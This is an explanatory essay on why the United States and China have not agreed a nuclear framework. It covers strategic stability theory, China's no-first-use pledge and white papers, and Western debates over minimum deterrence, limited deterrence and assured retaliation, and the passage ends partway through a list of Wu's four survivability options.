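# Chinese views of strategic stability and why the United States and China have not agreed on a nuclear framework

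## What strategic stability means and what agreement would have required

American officials and scholars use "strategic stability" to mean a condition in which neither of two nuclear-armed rivals gains by striking first or by building more weapons. Chinese specialists often use the term this way too, but in China it also covers the health of the whole political and military relationship between two powers. The United States and China have talked about nuclear weapons for more than twenty years, mostly through unofficial channels, but they have not agreed on what strategic stability means, and neither has accepted a limit on its forces in a deal with the other. Their forces are very unequal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, while the American stockpile holds more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and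 Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

### Deterrence and the weapons that survive

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Between nuclear powers, the threat depends on a second strike, which is retaliation with the weapons that survive an enemy's first attack. A country with hundreds of missiles still has a poor deterrent if an enemy could destroy nearly all of them on the ground.

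Thomas Schelling, an economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s, built much of the theory of strategic stability on the question of how many missiles a country would have left after an enemy attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he considered a treaty limiting both sides' missiles and warned that anyone who starts from this question may reach the opposite answer from someone who starts from disarmament. A very small force may be easier to wipe out, so cutting missiles on both sides may not make them safer.

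Suppose countries A and B each have 100 missiles standing in the open, at sites the other side has photographed, and each missile carries five warheads. If A fires 20 missiles, it can aim one warhead at every missile B owns. If this destroys 95 of them, B has 5 missiles left to fire at A's cities, and A still has 80. B would gain the same advantage by firing first.

Neither government wants a war, but in a crisis A's leaders would face 5 missiles if they struck first and 80 if they waited and B attacked. If harm is measured by the number of missiles they face, waiting is better only while the chance of a B attack is below 5 in 80, or about 6%. B's leaders are making the same calculation, and A's leaders know it. A's leaders must therefore allow for the chance that B will strike merely because it fears A is about to. This raises their estimate of the chance of an attack, which gives B more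 to fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, called this a "multiplier" effect and examined whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

Now suppose both countries move their missiles to submarines that are very hard to find. If A strikes first with 20 missiles, it destroys only 10 of B's and faces the remaining 90. If A waits and B fires 20 first, A faces the remaining 80. Striking first therefore leaves A worse off, however frightened its leaders are. The same is true for B, so each country is, oddly, safer when the other's weapons are safe.

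### Two kinds of stability, and what can upset them

With the submarines, A and B have crisis stability, meaning that neither has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. They are also close to arms-race stability, meaning that neither has an incentive to enlarge or improve its arsenal in response to the other's. With the missiles in the open, they have neither kind of stability. B, knowing that only 5 of its missiles would survive, will want 200 missiles or a new type that it can hide. A will see this as preparation for an attack and build more weapons too.

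Strategic stability is traditionally defined as the combination of crisis stability and arms-race stability. Li Bin, a nuclear specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sets out this definition in Kim's *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2021), a collection of paired American and Chinese essays. Li recommends keeping it because it is simple, transparent and based on worst-case assumptions, so it should work even between hostile powers. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy, defines stability slightly more broadly in the companion essay. He considers a nuclear relationship stable when neither side sees a growing risk of war, a need to strike first once war comes, or a chance of real advantage from changing its forces.

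Damage limitation is the effort to reduce the harm an enemy can inflict, by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight. Suppose A builds interceptors that can stop 10 missiles. They would make little difference if B launched all 100 of its missiles. But if A struck first and only 5 of B's missiles survived on their open sites, the interceptors could stop all 5, and A could expect no retaliation. A may sincerely regard its interceptors as a modest precaution, but B has good reason to see them as half of a plan for attack. Li applies the same reasoning to China, arguing that even a small American missile defence threatens China's deterrent because few Chinese warheads would be left to retaliate. Zhao (2026) writes in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that the United States presents damage limitation as a rational aim for a country with superior military capabilities, and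 rejects the charge that it is preparing to fight a nuclear war.

If both countries' nuclear forces can survive an attack and get past any defence, the countries are mutually vulnerable, meaning each can inflict unacceptable nuclear damage on the other whatever the other does first. How much damage is unacceptable depends on what the war is about. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, therefore proposed defining two countries as mutually vulnerable when neither can physically stop the other from causing destruction that outweighs the value of whatever they are fighting over. A weakness of the idea is that mutual vulnerability may not deter both sides equally. If one side cares far more about a disputed territory, it may accept risks that the other will not, even though each could destroy the other.

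The arithmetic of A and B also depends on leaders being able to count the missiles and read each other's intentions. Li describes how even a failed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system could do harm. The attacker might wrongly think it had worked and become more willing to risk a nuclear exchange. The victim might fear that it had lost control of its weapons and run checks, which the attacker could mistake for preparations to launch. When weapons and command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a country mobilising for a conventional war may look as though it is preparing for a nuclear one. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

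### What Washington brought from its dealings with Moscow

American strategists developed these ideas with the Soviet Union in mind, and Washington later brought them to its talks with Beijing. Perkovich points out that the United States and Russia are the only nuclear-armed states that have negotiated agreements to control nuclear arms. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Logan, in *Chinese Views of Strategic Stability*, notes that Washington and Moscow held different conceptions of stability during the Cold War, and that the differences influenced how each built its forces and approached arms control. They reached agreements anyway, so a common definition may be helpful but not strictly necessary.

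### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. In track 1.5 talks, officials join outside experts but take part in a private capacity. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, usually scholars and retired officials or officers.

Unofficial talks let people try out ideas without committing their governments to them. Roberts credits track 1.5 with producing shared insights and new proposals for reducing risk, but adds that it needs backing from official talks and protection from the ups and downs of the wider relationship. Perkovich thinks it possible that China's top leaders have still not heard what the United States concretely has in mind, despite many track 1.5 and track 2 meetings. Roberts, by contrast, complains that Beijing's reliance on unofficial channels denied the US government any chance to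 answer official Chinese objections.

Track 1 talks can include more than two governments. Officials from the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have met occasionally since 2010 in what they call the P5 process, most recently in New York in October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The meetings are informal, and none of the five governments has publicly described what the October session covered.

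### Four tests of convergence

If the United States and China were moving closer together on nuclear weapons, an outsider could expect to see a shared definition of strategic stability, acknowledged mutual vulnerability, regular official talks, and agreed limits or notifications. Any one of these could occur without the others.

Agreement would have required both governments to endorse the same definition of strategic stability. Specialists already agree a good deal, but that does not meet this requirement. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, finds that Chinese writings usually define strategic stability much as Western ones do, as the absence of incentives to escalate to nuclear war or to engage in an arms race. Zhao (2018), in *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability*, observed that Chinese experts were increasingly using the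 term for a relationship of mutual vulnerability. Roberts thinks that people exaggerate the gap between the two expert communities. But Perkovich found in 2022 that neither government had defined the term, and suspected that their senior officials had never discussed it.

How hard this test is to meet depends heavily on how broad the definition is. A narrow definition would need only the two elements Li describes, but even that has opponents in both countries. Some Chinese experts object to separating nuclear weapons from the rest of the relationship. Some American experts reject the goal of strategic stability with China altogether, either because they believe damage limitation is achievable or because they fear that stability at the nuclear level would leave Japan more exposed to conventional pressure.

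A broad definition would require far more. Under the one Perkovich drafted for discussion, the United States would not try to subvert the Chinese government or encourage Taiwan to move towards independence, and China would not physically change the status quo in any territory, Taiwan included. Both sides would also observe codes of conduct at sea. Such an agreement would settle most of their disputes, and it seems unlikely to come before a nuclear deal.

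As of December 2026, strategic stability has no agreed definition. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the text published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, commits the three countries to "maintaining strategic stability" but does not define it. The declaration was made on 19 November. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump also adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" in 2026, but it describes the whole relationship between their countries.

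**Acknowledged mutual vulnerability** requires each government to say publicly that it cannot escape the other's retaliation, and to have weapons programmes that fit what it says. Two countries can be vulnerable to each other without their governments admitting it. Roberts, whom Perkovich quotes, expects the United States to live in a relationship of mutual vulnerability with China whether or not it accepts this politically. Declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war is not enough, because a government may believe that and still buy defences in the hope of losing less. Both governments have reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but as of December 2026 Washington has not acknowledged mutual vulnerability to Beijing and plans much larger missile defences, under the name "Golden Dome".

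**Regular official talks** would be bilateral track 1 meetings on nuclear weapons, held on a schedule that continues despite disputes over other subjects. A single meeting would not be enough, nor would a summit at which the leaders touch on the matter. As of December 2026, the two countries last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023 and have since had only quiet contacts on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings and the promise of a three-way dialogue with Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

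**Agreed limits or notifications.** A limit restricts the number, type or deployment of weapons. Because the two arsenals are so unequal, negotiators would first have to decide whether to set the same ceiling for both countries or different ones. They would then need a way to verify compliance, and Perkovich considers on-site inspections infeasible for now.

Advance notice of a missile test is a typical confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. It requires much less than an arms limit, but it would count as agreement only if the two countries had a standing arrangement on what to announce and how far in advance, so that notice did not depend on one side's goodwill. As of December 2026, they have agreed on no limits and no such rule for missile launches. CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification*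 (2026) reports that when Washington complained that China had given at most two hours' notice of a submarine-launched missile test in July, China's disarmament ambassador described the notice as a goodwill gesture.

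## China's declared nuclear policy: minimum deterrence and no first use

Beijing treats notice of a missile test as a gesture rather than a duty. This fits its approach to nuclear policy since its first nuclear test in 1964, which has been to declare what it will and will not do and invite the other nuclear powers to declare the same. Its central declaration is no first use (NFU), a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The government also promises to keep its arsenal small. Many scholars call this combination minimum deterrence, which means relying on a small force that can inflict some nuclear retaliation, without trying to match the opponent's arsenal. The government calls it a "self-defensive nuclear strategy".

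### The statement of 16 October 1964

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) presented the test that day as an answer to American "nuclear blackmail", the usual Chinese phrase for coercing a state with nuclear threats. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, recalls that President Truman spoke in November 1950 of using nuclear weapons against Chinese soldiers in Korea, and that the Eisenhower administration threatened in May 1953 to use them to end the war. Mao Zedong also judged that China could not trust a Soviet offer of nuclear protection. In January 1955, the leadership decided to build a nuclear industry.

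China's government argued in 1964 that a few states were using their nuclear monopoly to threaten everyone else. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," it complained. It claimed that once their opponents also had the bomb, threats would lose much of their effect and a complete ban on nuclear weapons would become more likely. It dismissed as a fraud designed to preserve the monopoly the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up all nuclear tests except underground ones. The nuclear powers have never come close to a complete ban on nuclear weapons, but the argument about threats helps explain the force China later built. A state that wants only to blunt threats can do so with a smaller arsenal than its opponent's, as long as the opponent cannot be sure of escaping retaliation.

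On the day of the nuclear test, the government also repeated Mao's saying that the atom bomb is a "paper tiger" and held that people, not weapons, decide wars. Niu, drawing on Chinese specialists, explains that Mao despised the bomb in grand strategy but recognised its tactical value, especially when an aggressor had a monopoly on it. Zhu Guangya, one of the founders of the weapons programme, saw little difference in effect between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons, which implied that even small ones were useless as ordinary battlefield weapons. Niu believes that most of China's top leaders and nuclear scientists share Zhu's view. Chinese scholars have therefore written little about fighting with tactical nuclear weapons, even after they gained more academic freedom in the 1980s.

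China made its no-first-use (NFU) pledge in the same statement, promising not to start a nuclear exchange "at any time and under any circumstances". It also proposed a summit of all the world's countries, where the nuclear powers would promise, as a first step, not to use their weapons against anyone, including each other. Taken literally, that promise would go further than NFU, because it would rule out even retaliation.

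China gave up little when it pledged no first use, because it had exploded only one device and striking first at a superpower would have invited its own destruction. The pledge also followed from the rest of its doctrine, since a government that thinks nuclear weapons cannot win wars has little reason to use them first.

### From the first white papers to 2025

The Chinese government published no official nuclear strategy until 2006. Before then, its fullest statements on nuclear policy were in its arms control papers. China's State Council Information Office (1995), which publishes the government's policy papers, issued the first of these in November 1995 and others in 2005 and 2025. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, compared all three and found the same commitments in each: NFU, no nuclear weapons stationed abroad, no nuclear umbrella for other countries, and a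 force no larger than national security requires. In *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005), the office supported its claim of "utmost restraint" by noting that China had conducted the fewest nuclear tests of the five recognised nuclear states and had closed a weapons research base in Qinghai province. It also said the NFU policy would not change.

The State Council Information Office set out the strategy the following year in *China's National Defense in 2006*. The stated goal was to deter other countries from using nuclear weapons against China or threatening to do so. The reference to threats reflects the same concern with blackmail that China expressed in 1964. The office named two principles, "counterattack in self-defense" and "limited development", and said that China was building a "lean and effective" force under the direct command of the Central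 Military Commission, the Communist Party body that controls the armed forces.

China's next defence paper explained for the first time how its nuclear force would behave in a crisis. According to Kristensen's (2009) summary in *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, China's missiles are aimed at no country in peacetime, go on alert and prepare to retaliate under a nuclear threat, and strike back after a nuclear attack. Kristensen expected crews on alert to disperse mobile missiles and fit any warheads not already attached.

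China left no first use out of the nuclear passage of its 2013 defence white paper, and some American experts concluded that Beijing was abandoning the policy. The 2015 white paper, quoted in Xia's *China's Nuclear Doctrine* (2016), again committed China to no first use and to the "minimum level" of nuclear capability that its security required. It also promised better early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid reaction and survivability. According to a 2020 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, this was the first time a Chinese defence white paper had promised to improve early warning for the nuclear forces.

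The State Council Information Office published China's current statement of nuclear policy, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), on 27 November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls it the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about twenty years. The Chinese paper keeps two familiar phrases, describing a "lean and effective" force with capabilities at "the minimum level required for national security". It also includes early warning and rapid response, presenting them as part of building a lean force.

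In 2005 the office described global strategic stability as something arms control policy should protect. In 2025 it also gave protecting that stability as a purpose of modernising China's own nuclear forces. Rust (2025), working from the Chinese text in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, takes this to mean that Beijing believes a secure second strike calms world tensions, perhaps by making a first strike against China less likely. That is ordinary stability theory, and an American strategist could accept it if the new weapons were meant only to ensure that China's forces could survive an attack. The phrase "limited development", used in 2006, does not appear in the 2025 account of nuclear policy. The office repeated that China will never join a nuclear arms race, but it now defined this as a race in spending, quantity or scale, without mentioning quality.

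China can expand its arsenal and still describe it as the minimum needed for deterrence, because the government has never said how many warheads that requires and the number depends on what an enemy can do. Suppose China's leaders thought that 20 warheads landing on an enemy's cities would be enough to deter it. If they expected a first strike to destroy nine in ten of their warheads, and missile defences to stop half of the rest, they would need 400. If the defences improved to stop three-quarters, they would need 800, although their aim had not changed. A planner could therefore defend almost any total as the minimum by making pessimistic enough assumptions. Outsiders cannot test China's claim to keep a minimum arsenal without knowing those assumptions, which Beijing does not publish.

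### What no first use promises and what it leaves open

China pledges not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It also pledges unconditionally never to use or threaten to use them against countries that do not have them or regions that have banned them by treaty. The second pledge covers Japan and South Korea, even though both host American bases.

The pledge leaves unclear how China would respond to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces. Precise conventional missiles might destroy launchers or command posts, and a cyberattack might disable them. Xia reports that some Chinese experts want the pledge to include a condition that China would treat a conventional strike on its strategic forces as a nuclear attack and respond accordingly. One Chinese professor suggested a similar idea to policy planners in the government and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and neither group was enthusiastic.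 However, Kristensen wrote in 2009 that some Chinese officials privately insisted a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would count as nuclear. In 2020 the Carnegie Endowment paper described open doubts about an unconditional pledge as a minority view that did not appear to have influenced policy.

It could be risky for Beijing to say whether it would use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional strike on its nuclear missiles. Ruling out nuclear retaliation might make such a strike more tempting, while threatening it would make China's unconditional no-first-use pledge conditional. American participants in unofficial talks have asked their Chinese counterparts how China would respond, mainly to find out how firm the pledge was, but some of the Chinese took the question as a veiled threat. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests avoiding the problem by having all nuclear-armed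 states promise not to attack one another's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. India and Pakistan have already agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, but the broader promise would be hard to verify.

Territory is another source of doubt. In its 2010 report on the Chinese military, which Xia quotes, the Pentagon asked whether NFU would apply to a demonstration shot, a high-altitude burst, or strikes on land that China considers its own, of which Taiwan is the obvious case. Mark Schneider, an American analyst, went further and argued that NFU does not cover Taiwan. He cited a 2006 remark by the former Chinese ambassador Sha Zukang that if the Taiwanese declared independence, China would "do the business at any cost". This is thin evidence, because the words Schneider quoted do not mention nuclear weapons. China's official promise applies "under any circumstances", which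 makes no exception for Taiwan, demonstration shots or high-altitude bursts. The Pentagon could fairly say, however, that Chinese officials had not confirmed this reading when asked.

No first use is hardest to apply to an attack that has begun but not yet landed. Launch on warning means firing missiles once sensors detect an incoming strike, before its warheads explode. In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, Chinese military scholars argued that China could do this without violating no first use if it had confirmed that an enemy had launched nuclear missiles. The argument works if "use" means launching a weapon. But if China fired in response to a false warning, it would start a nuclear war while believing that it was keeping its promise.

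This could hardly happen under China's older practice. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a policy of delayed retaliation, in which leaders might wait days or weeks after a nuclear attack to establish who had attacked and on what scale before responding. Launch on warning would give them a few minutes. The paper says that adopting it might leave NFU formally intact, but advises against it because China's increasingly mobile forces could already retaliate after absorbing a first strike.

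### The proposal for a mutual pledge

China does not make its no-first-use (NFU) pledge conditional on reciprocity, but it has long asked the other recognised nuclear states to adopt the same policy. In January 1994 it sent a draft treaty on mutual no first use to the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Niu links the timing to Russia's 1993 decision to drop the NFU pledge it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In September 1994 Russia and China agreed not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, but Russia did not restore its general pledge.

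The United States has agreed to a weaker commitment than no first use. In June 1998 it and China declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other, and in May 2000 all five nuclear-weapon states said their weapons were aimed at no country. Kristensen explains that in American usage such a statement concerns the targeting data stored in a missile's guidance system, not how ready the missile is to fire. These statements do not limit when a government may use its weapons.

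China again proposed a mutual no-first-use pledge among the five in July 2024, in a working paper for a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. This time it offered a choice between a treaty and a political statement. It renewed the call in the 2025 white paper, arguing that the pledge would lower strategic risks and help to avoid arms races.

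The proposed treaty would require more of the United States than of China. China would be committing to a policy it already declares, while the United States would have to give up the threat to use nuclear weapons first, which it has kept available since the Cold War, including on behalf of its allies. In the same white paper, China urged nuclear states to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their "collective security policies" as well as their national ones, and objected to extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. An American official could believe China is sincere and still see the treaty as a demand to weaken the alliances that constrain China.

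### How believable is the pledge?

Many Americans doubt that China's no-first-use (NFU) pledge is sincere, or at least that it would last. Kristensen argued in 2009 that if an enemy invaded China with conventional forces and threatened the survival of the state, NFU would require the leadership to lose the war without using its nuclear weapons, which he found "hardly a credible policy". Beijing's promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states would also protect American bases in Japan, and Kristensen questioned whether it would hold if aircraft from those bases were bombing China. A government can also withdraw a pledge, as Moscow did in 1993.

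Such suspicion does not show that Chinese leaders secretly plan to strike first. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2010 that some PLA officers had written about conditions for first use, but that there was no sign national leaders would accept them. Larry Wortzel, an American PLA specialist whom Xia quotes, found that NFU is widely accepted at every level of the force, although nuclear strategists "chafe" at it and some younger ones leave open the possibility of moving away from it.

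Chinese specialists reply that foreigners should look at China's weapons as well as its statements. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whom Xia cites, argues that a country that intends to keep an NFU pledge will build a much smaller and simpler arsenal, on lower alert, than one that wants the option of going first. When Zhang made this argument, before the 2013 white paper, China's force fitted that description. It was far smaller than America's or Russia's, and its missile troops planned and trained on the assumption that they would absorb a nuclear attack before firing. They kept warheads apart from missiles, so a launch would require preparations that a weapon on constant alert does not need.

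Xia describes how the force would survive an attack. In 1979 the leadership decided to build a network of deep tunnels, later known as the underground Great Wall, to protect missile units from a first strike. Workers completed it in 1995, and crews can live there for up to a month. Units have three levels of readiness: routine training; moving to firing positions or preparing to move; and full readiness, with warheads and fuel in place. Only the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A government planning to strike first would have less need to spend sixteen years building such shelters, although none of this makes first use impossible.

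China's buildup has weakened part of this reply, because the size of its arsenal no longer separates the two possibilities as clearly as Zhang's test requires. The Arms Control Association reports that American intelligence agencies expect China to have roughly 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 600, with most able to reach the United States. That would still be far fewer than the United States has, and a government committed to retaliation might want them all to overcome better defences.

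Storing warheads apart from missiles was evidence only of China's peacetime posture, since its alert procedure would bring them together in a crisis, when the pledge mattered most. The evidence is also getting old. Kristensen was already less sure in 2009 about solid-fuel missiles than about the older liquid-fuel ones, and the Carnegie Endowment paper said in 2020 only that observers believed China kept its warheads separate. American intelligence has since concluded that China is developing the components for a form of launch on warning with its new silo-based missiles. The Arms Control Association notes that the 2025 white paper mentions these capabilities but does not confirm the claim. If the American assessment is right, those missiles would need their warheads already fitted, because there would be no time to fetch them.

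Niu reports that Chinese experts instead expect a larger arsenal to make launch on warning less likely, because a country confident in its second strike can wait before responding. This argument is persuasive for mobile missiles and submarines, but less so for missiles in silos, whose fixed locations an enemy can target in advance.

Other parts of the reply have held up better. Niu points out that foreign concern about China's build-up has centred on intercontinental missiles, not the low-yield or tactical weapons that a state planning limited first use would probably want. Niu also argues that China has never made a nuclear threat in any of its disputes, and that breaking NFU would do China more harm because it has promoted the policy abroad for so long. Training is harder to judge from outside, because a crew may rehearse a launch in much the same way whether or not the imagined enemy has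 already struck.

More openness about warheads and alert levels would help to settle the matter, but Beijing regards its no-first-use (NFU) pledge as sufficient transparency. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper describes China's defensive strategy and NFU policy as "the most practical measure of transparency". Western governments want more transparency about the arsenal itself, and Mokry observes that the white paper avoids engaging with that demand.

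## Minimal, limited or assured retaliation: how Western scholars classify China's posture

Beijing makes promises about its nuclear weapons rather than disclosing figures, so outsiders have to infer how much nuclear force its leaders think they need from its missiles, speeches and military textbooks. Western scholars have given three main answers. Minimum deterrence requires only a few weapons that might reach their targets. Limited deterrence requires a larger, more varied force for controlling escalation and fighting a nuclear war short of an all-out exchange. Assured retaliation falls between the two and requires that enough weapons survive a first strike for China to retaliate with confidence.

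### Minimum deterrence: reading beliefs from a small arsenal

Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, made a well-known case for minimum deterrence in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007). His central claim, quoted in Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), is that Chinese policy reflects a belief that deterrence is "relatively insensitive" to the size, configuration and readiness of nuclear forces. Leaders who believe this have little reason to expand an arsenal from ten missiles to a hundred, or to keep the missiles ready to fire.

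The best evidence for this reading is how little China built when it could have built more. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, cite estimates of about 75 warheads a decade after the first test and at most 151 in 1985, when the American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times larger. In the early 1990s China reportedly had only four missiles that could reach Washington. Its one missile submarine had never gone on patrol. China had enough fissile material for a larger force. Leaders who thought deterrence required certainty would probably not have accepted such a small one for thirty years.

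Fravel and Medeiros object that Lewis infers the belief from the size of the arsenal instead of documenting it. They describe several other causes a small arsenal could have. The Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 left the PLA without the expertise to develop a nuclear strategy until the mid-1980s. Secrecy kept officials from discussing the subject, and for decades nobody questioned the views of Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping.

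China's recent build-up makes the objection harder to answer, because if a few missiles showed that China's leaders found deterrence easy, hundreds of new silos suggest that they no longer do. Lewis may still have been right about the period the book describes.

### Limited deterrence: a strategists' wish list and the weapons that followed

In the mid-1990s Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, studied the writings of Chinese strategists and concluded that they had never really accepted minimum deterrence. *Chinese Approaches to Nuclear Warfighting* (Johnson, 2019) summarises his argument. Johnston found that since the late 1980s the strategists had been developing a concept of limited deterrence for China to adopt when conditions allowed. It called for accurate missiles that could survive an attack, shorter-range nuclear missiles to strike military targets, missile defences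 and early-warning satellites. These were meant to deter both conventional and nuclear war and, if deterrence failed, to make the enemy back down.

The texts Johnston studied are good evidence that people inside the system wanted such a force, but weaker evidence about the leaders, who alone could order one. In 2010, some fifteen years after Johnston wrote, Fravel and Medeiros found that China had still not turned to nuclear warfighting.

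James Johnson argues that China has since shifted towards limited warfighting in practice, without announcing it. Johnson defines warfighting broadly, to include denying an enemy victory, controlling escalation and forcing an end to a war on acceptable terms, possibly by using tactical nuclear weapons first. The evidence is mostly about weapons, including missiles with several warheads that can hit separate targets, bombers with a possible nuclear role and, above all, the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead as far as Guam. The Pentagon described the DF-26 as China's first precision-strike capability against targets in the region. Johnson also cites PLA writings on "integrated strategic deterrence", which combines nuclear, conventional, space and cyber forces.

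Much of this hardware would be just as useful for retaliation. Mobile launchers are harder to destroy, and extra warheads help a missile get past defences. Johnson also reads Xi's instructions to the Rocket Force, the missile service announced in 2015, as embracing warfighting. But in the passage quoted, Xi calls for "credible and reliable nuclear deterrence" and the ability to strike back, which assured retaliation also requires. The DF-26 is harder to reconcile with assured retaliation, because a country that wanted only to threaten American cities would not need an accurate nuclear missile with regional range. Johnson concedes that only a few Chinese strategists have openly called for a move to warfighting.

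### Assured retaliation and "limited ambiguity"

Fravel and Medeiros rely on the memoirs, chronologies and collected military works of Mao, Deng and the men who ran the weapons programme, along with PLA textbooks. In these sources, the leaders share the view in China's official policy that nuclear weapons are for deterring attack and coercion, not for winning wars. A few months after the first test, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that having a few bombs was "just fine". Deng told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that anyone who tried to destroy China would "suffer some retaliation". Fravel and Medeiros conclude that the leaders wanted a small force that could survive an attack and do unacceptable damage in reply.

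The word "assured" is open to question because Fravel and Medeiros themselves find no evidence that Mao or Deng had views on what a credible second strike would require. Both leaders also left "unacceptable damage" undefined, and Deng's "some retaliation" fits Lewis's reading about as well as theirs. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist who wrote *Certainty of Uncertainty* at Renmin University in Beijing, notes that Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, wanted only "the rudimentary means of counter strike". Wu takes this to mean that Nie expected retaliation to be possible, not certain.

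Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, tested the reading against newer sources: the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, more than sixty articles from the PLA journal *Foreign Military Arts*, and interviews with military and civilian experts in Beijing in 2014. They could not interview anyone who planned or operated China's nuclear missiles. The PLA's texts from 1987 to 2013 described only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack. Chinese experts considered American missile defence the most serious threat to China's deterrent. They worried less about long-range conventional weapons, because most doubted that the United States could find China's mobile missiles.

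Cunningham and Fravel also found what they call "limited ambiguity" over how no first use applies to a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. In the mid-2000s, Chinese specialists debated this case, along with attacks on targets such as the Three Gorges Dam. The government kept the pledge but did not resolve the ambiguity. Interviewees indicated that it had decided how to respond to an attack on its nuclear forces but would not reveal the decision. Some thought China might retaliate with nuclear weapons if the attack spread radiation or destroyed its ability to strike back. PLA scholars saw an advantage in this ambiguity, writing in the 2013 textbook that people speaking "with different voices" can sometimes deter better than people who all say the same thing.

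This ambiguity helps China deter conventional strikes on its missile bases without building more missiles, because American planners have to treat such a strike as the possible start of a nuclear war. Cunningham and Fravel warn that the ambiguity could backfire by convincing Americans that China would drop its no-first-use pledge in a crisis. The United States might then build more defences and plan conventional strikes on China's missiles, starting the arms race China had hoped to avoid.

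Most of the interviewees were not very worried, because they thought neither side would have enough at stake in a crisis to risk nuclear war. Cunningham and Fravel think this optimism is unwarranted, because Americans do not share it and the Chinese probably underestimate how much Washington cares about its allies. Some Chinese scholars remain optimistic. Wu (2021) argues in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* that a major conventional war is extremely unlikely to turn nuclear by accident, though keeping the risk low requires restraint from both sides.

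Cunningham and Fravel predicted that China would keep both no first use and its retaliatory strategy, and would respond to American defences with a modestly larger and better-protected force. China then had roughly sixty missiles that could reach some part of the United States. Interviewees disagreed about how many it would have in future, and Cunningham and Fravel found 100 or 200 the more plausible estimate. Their forecast about strategy has held up fairly well, but their forecast about size has not, since China has built more than 300 new silos. They could fairly reply that they had tied the size of the force to American defences, but this makes their theory as hard to test as Beijing's claim to keep a minimum arsenal.

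### The arithmetic of retaliation

The disagreement between minimum deterrence and assured retaliation is largely about one sum:

*warheads arriving = warheads before the attack × share surviving − warheads intercepted*

The numbers in this example do not describe any real force. Suppose 10% of a country's warheads survive a first strike. If it started with 20, it has 2 left, and if it started with 600, it has 60. If the attacker also has a defence that can stop 10 warheads, the smaller force can no longer retaliate, while the larger one can still land 50.

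The average number of surviving warheads does not fully show the risk an attacker faces. If each of the 20 warheads has an independent 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attacker with no defences would therefore run a high risk of retaliation, which is roughly what minimum deterrence relies on. If the attacker's defences can stop 10 warheads, at least 11 would have to survive for any to get through, which is extremely unlikely. The warheads' chances of survival are also not really independent, because an attacker that discovers how the country hides its missiles may destroy all of them at once.

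China can respond by building more warheads or by protecting the ones it has. One of Cunningham and Fravel's interviewees thought at least ten missiles should get through. With one warhead per missile and the same defence, China would need 200 warheads if 10% survived, but only 40 if half did. Another Chinese expert, speaking in an unofficial dialogue, wanted China to have 100 more missiles than the United States has interceptors, so each new interceptor would justify another missile.

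### How much would survive: Wu's modelling

Wu has tried to estimate how many Chinese weapons would really survive. The 2013 article sets a strict test for assured retaliation: some weapons must survive and be usable after a surprise attack that comes with no warning, while the force is at its normal level of alert. Wu identifies four ways to pass:

- building so many weapons that it does not matter how easily an enemy could destroy any one of them;
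- keeping at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times;
- holding missiles in silos on alert and launching them on warning;
- keeping mobile missiles constantly moving at random.

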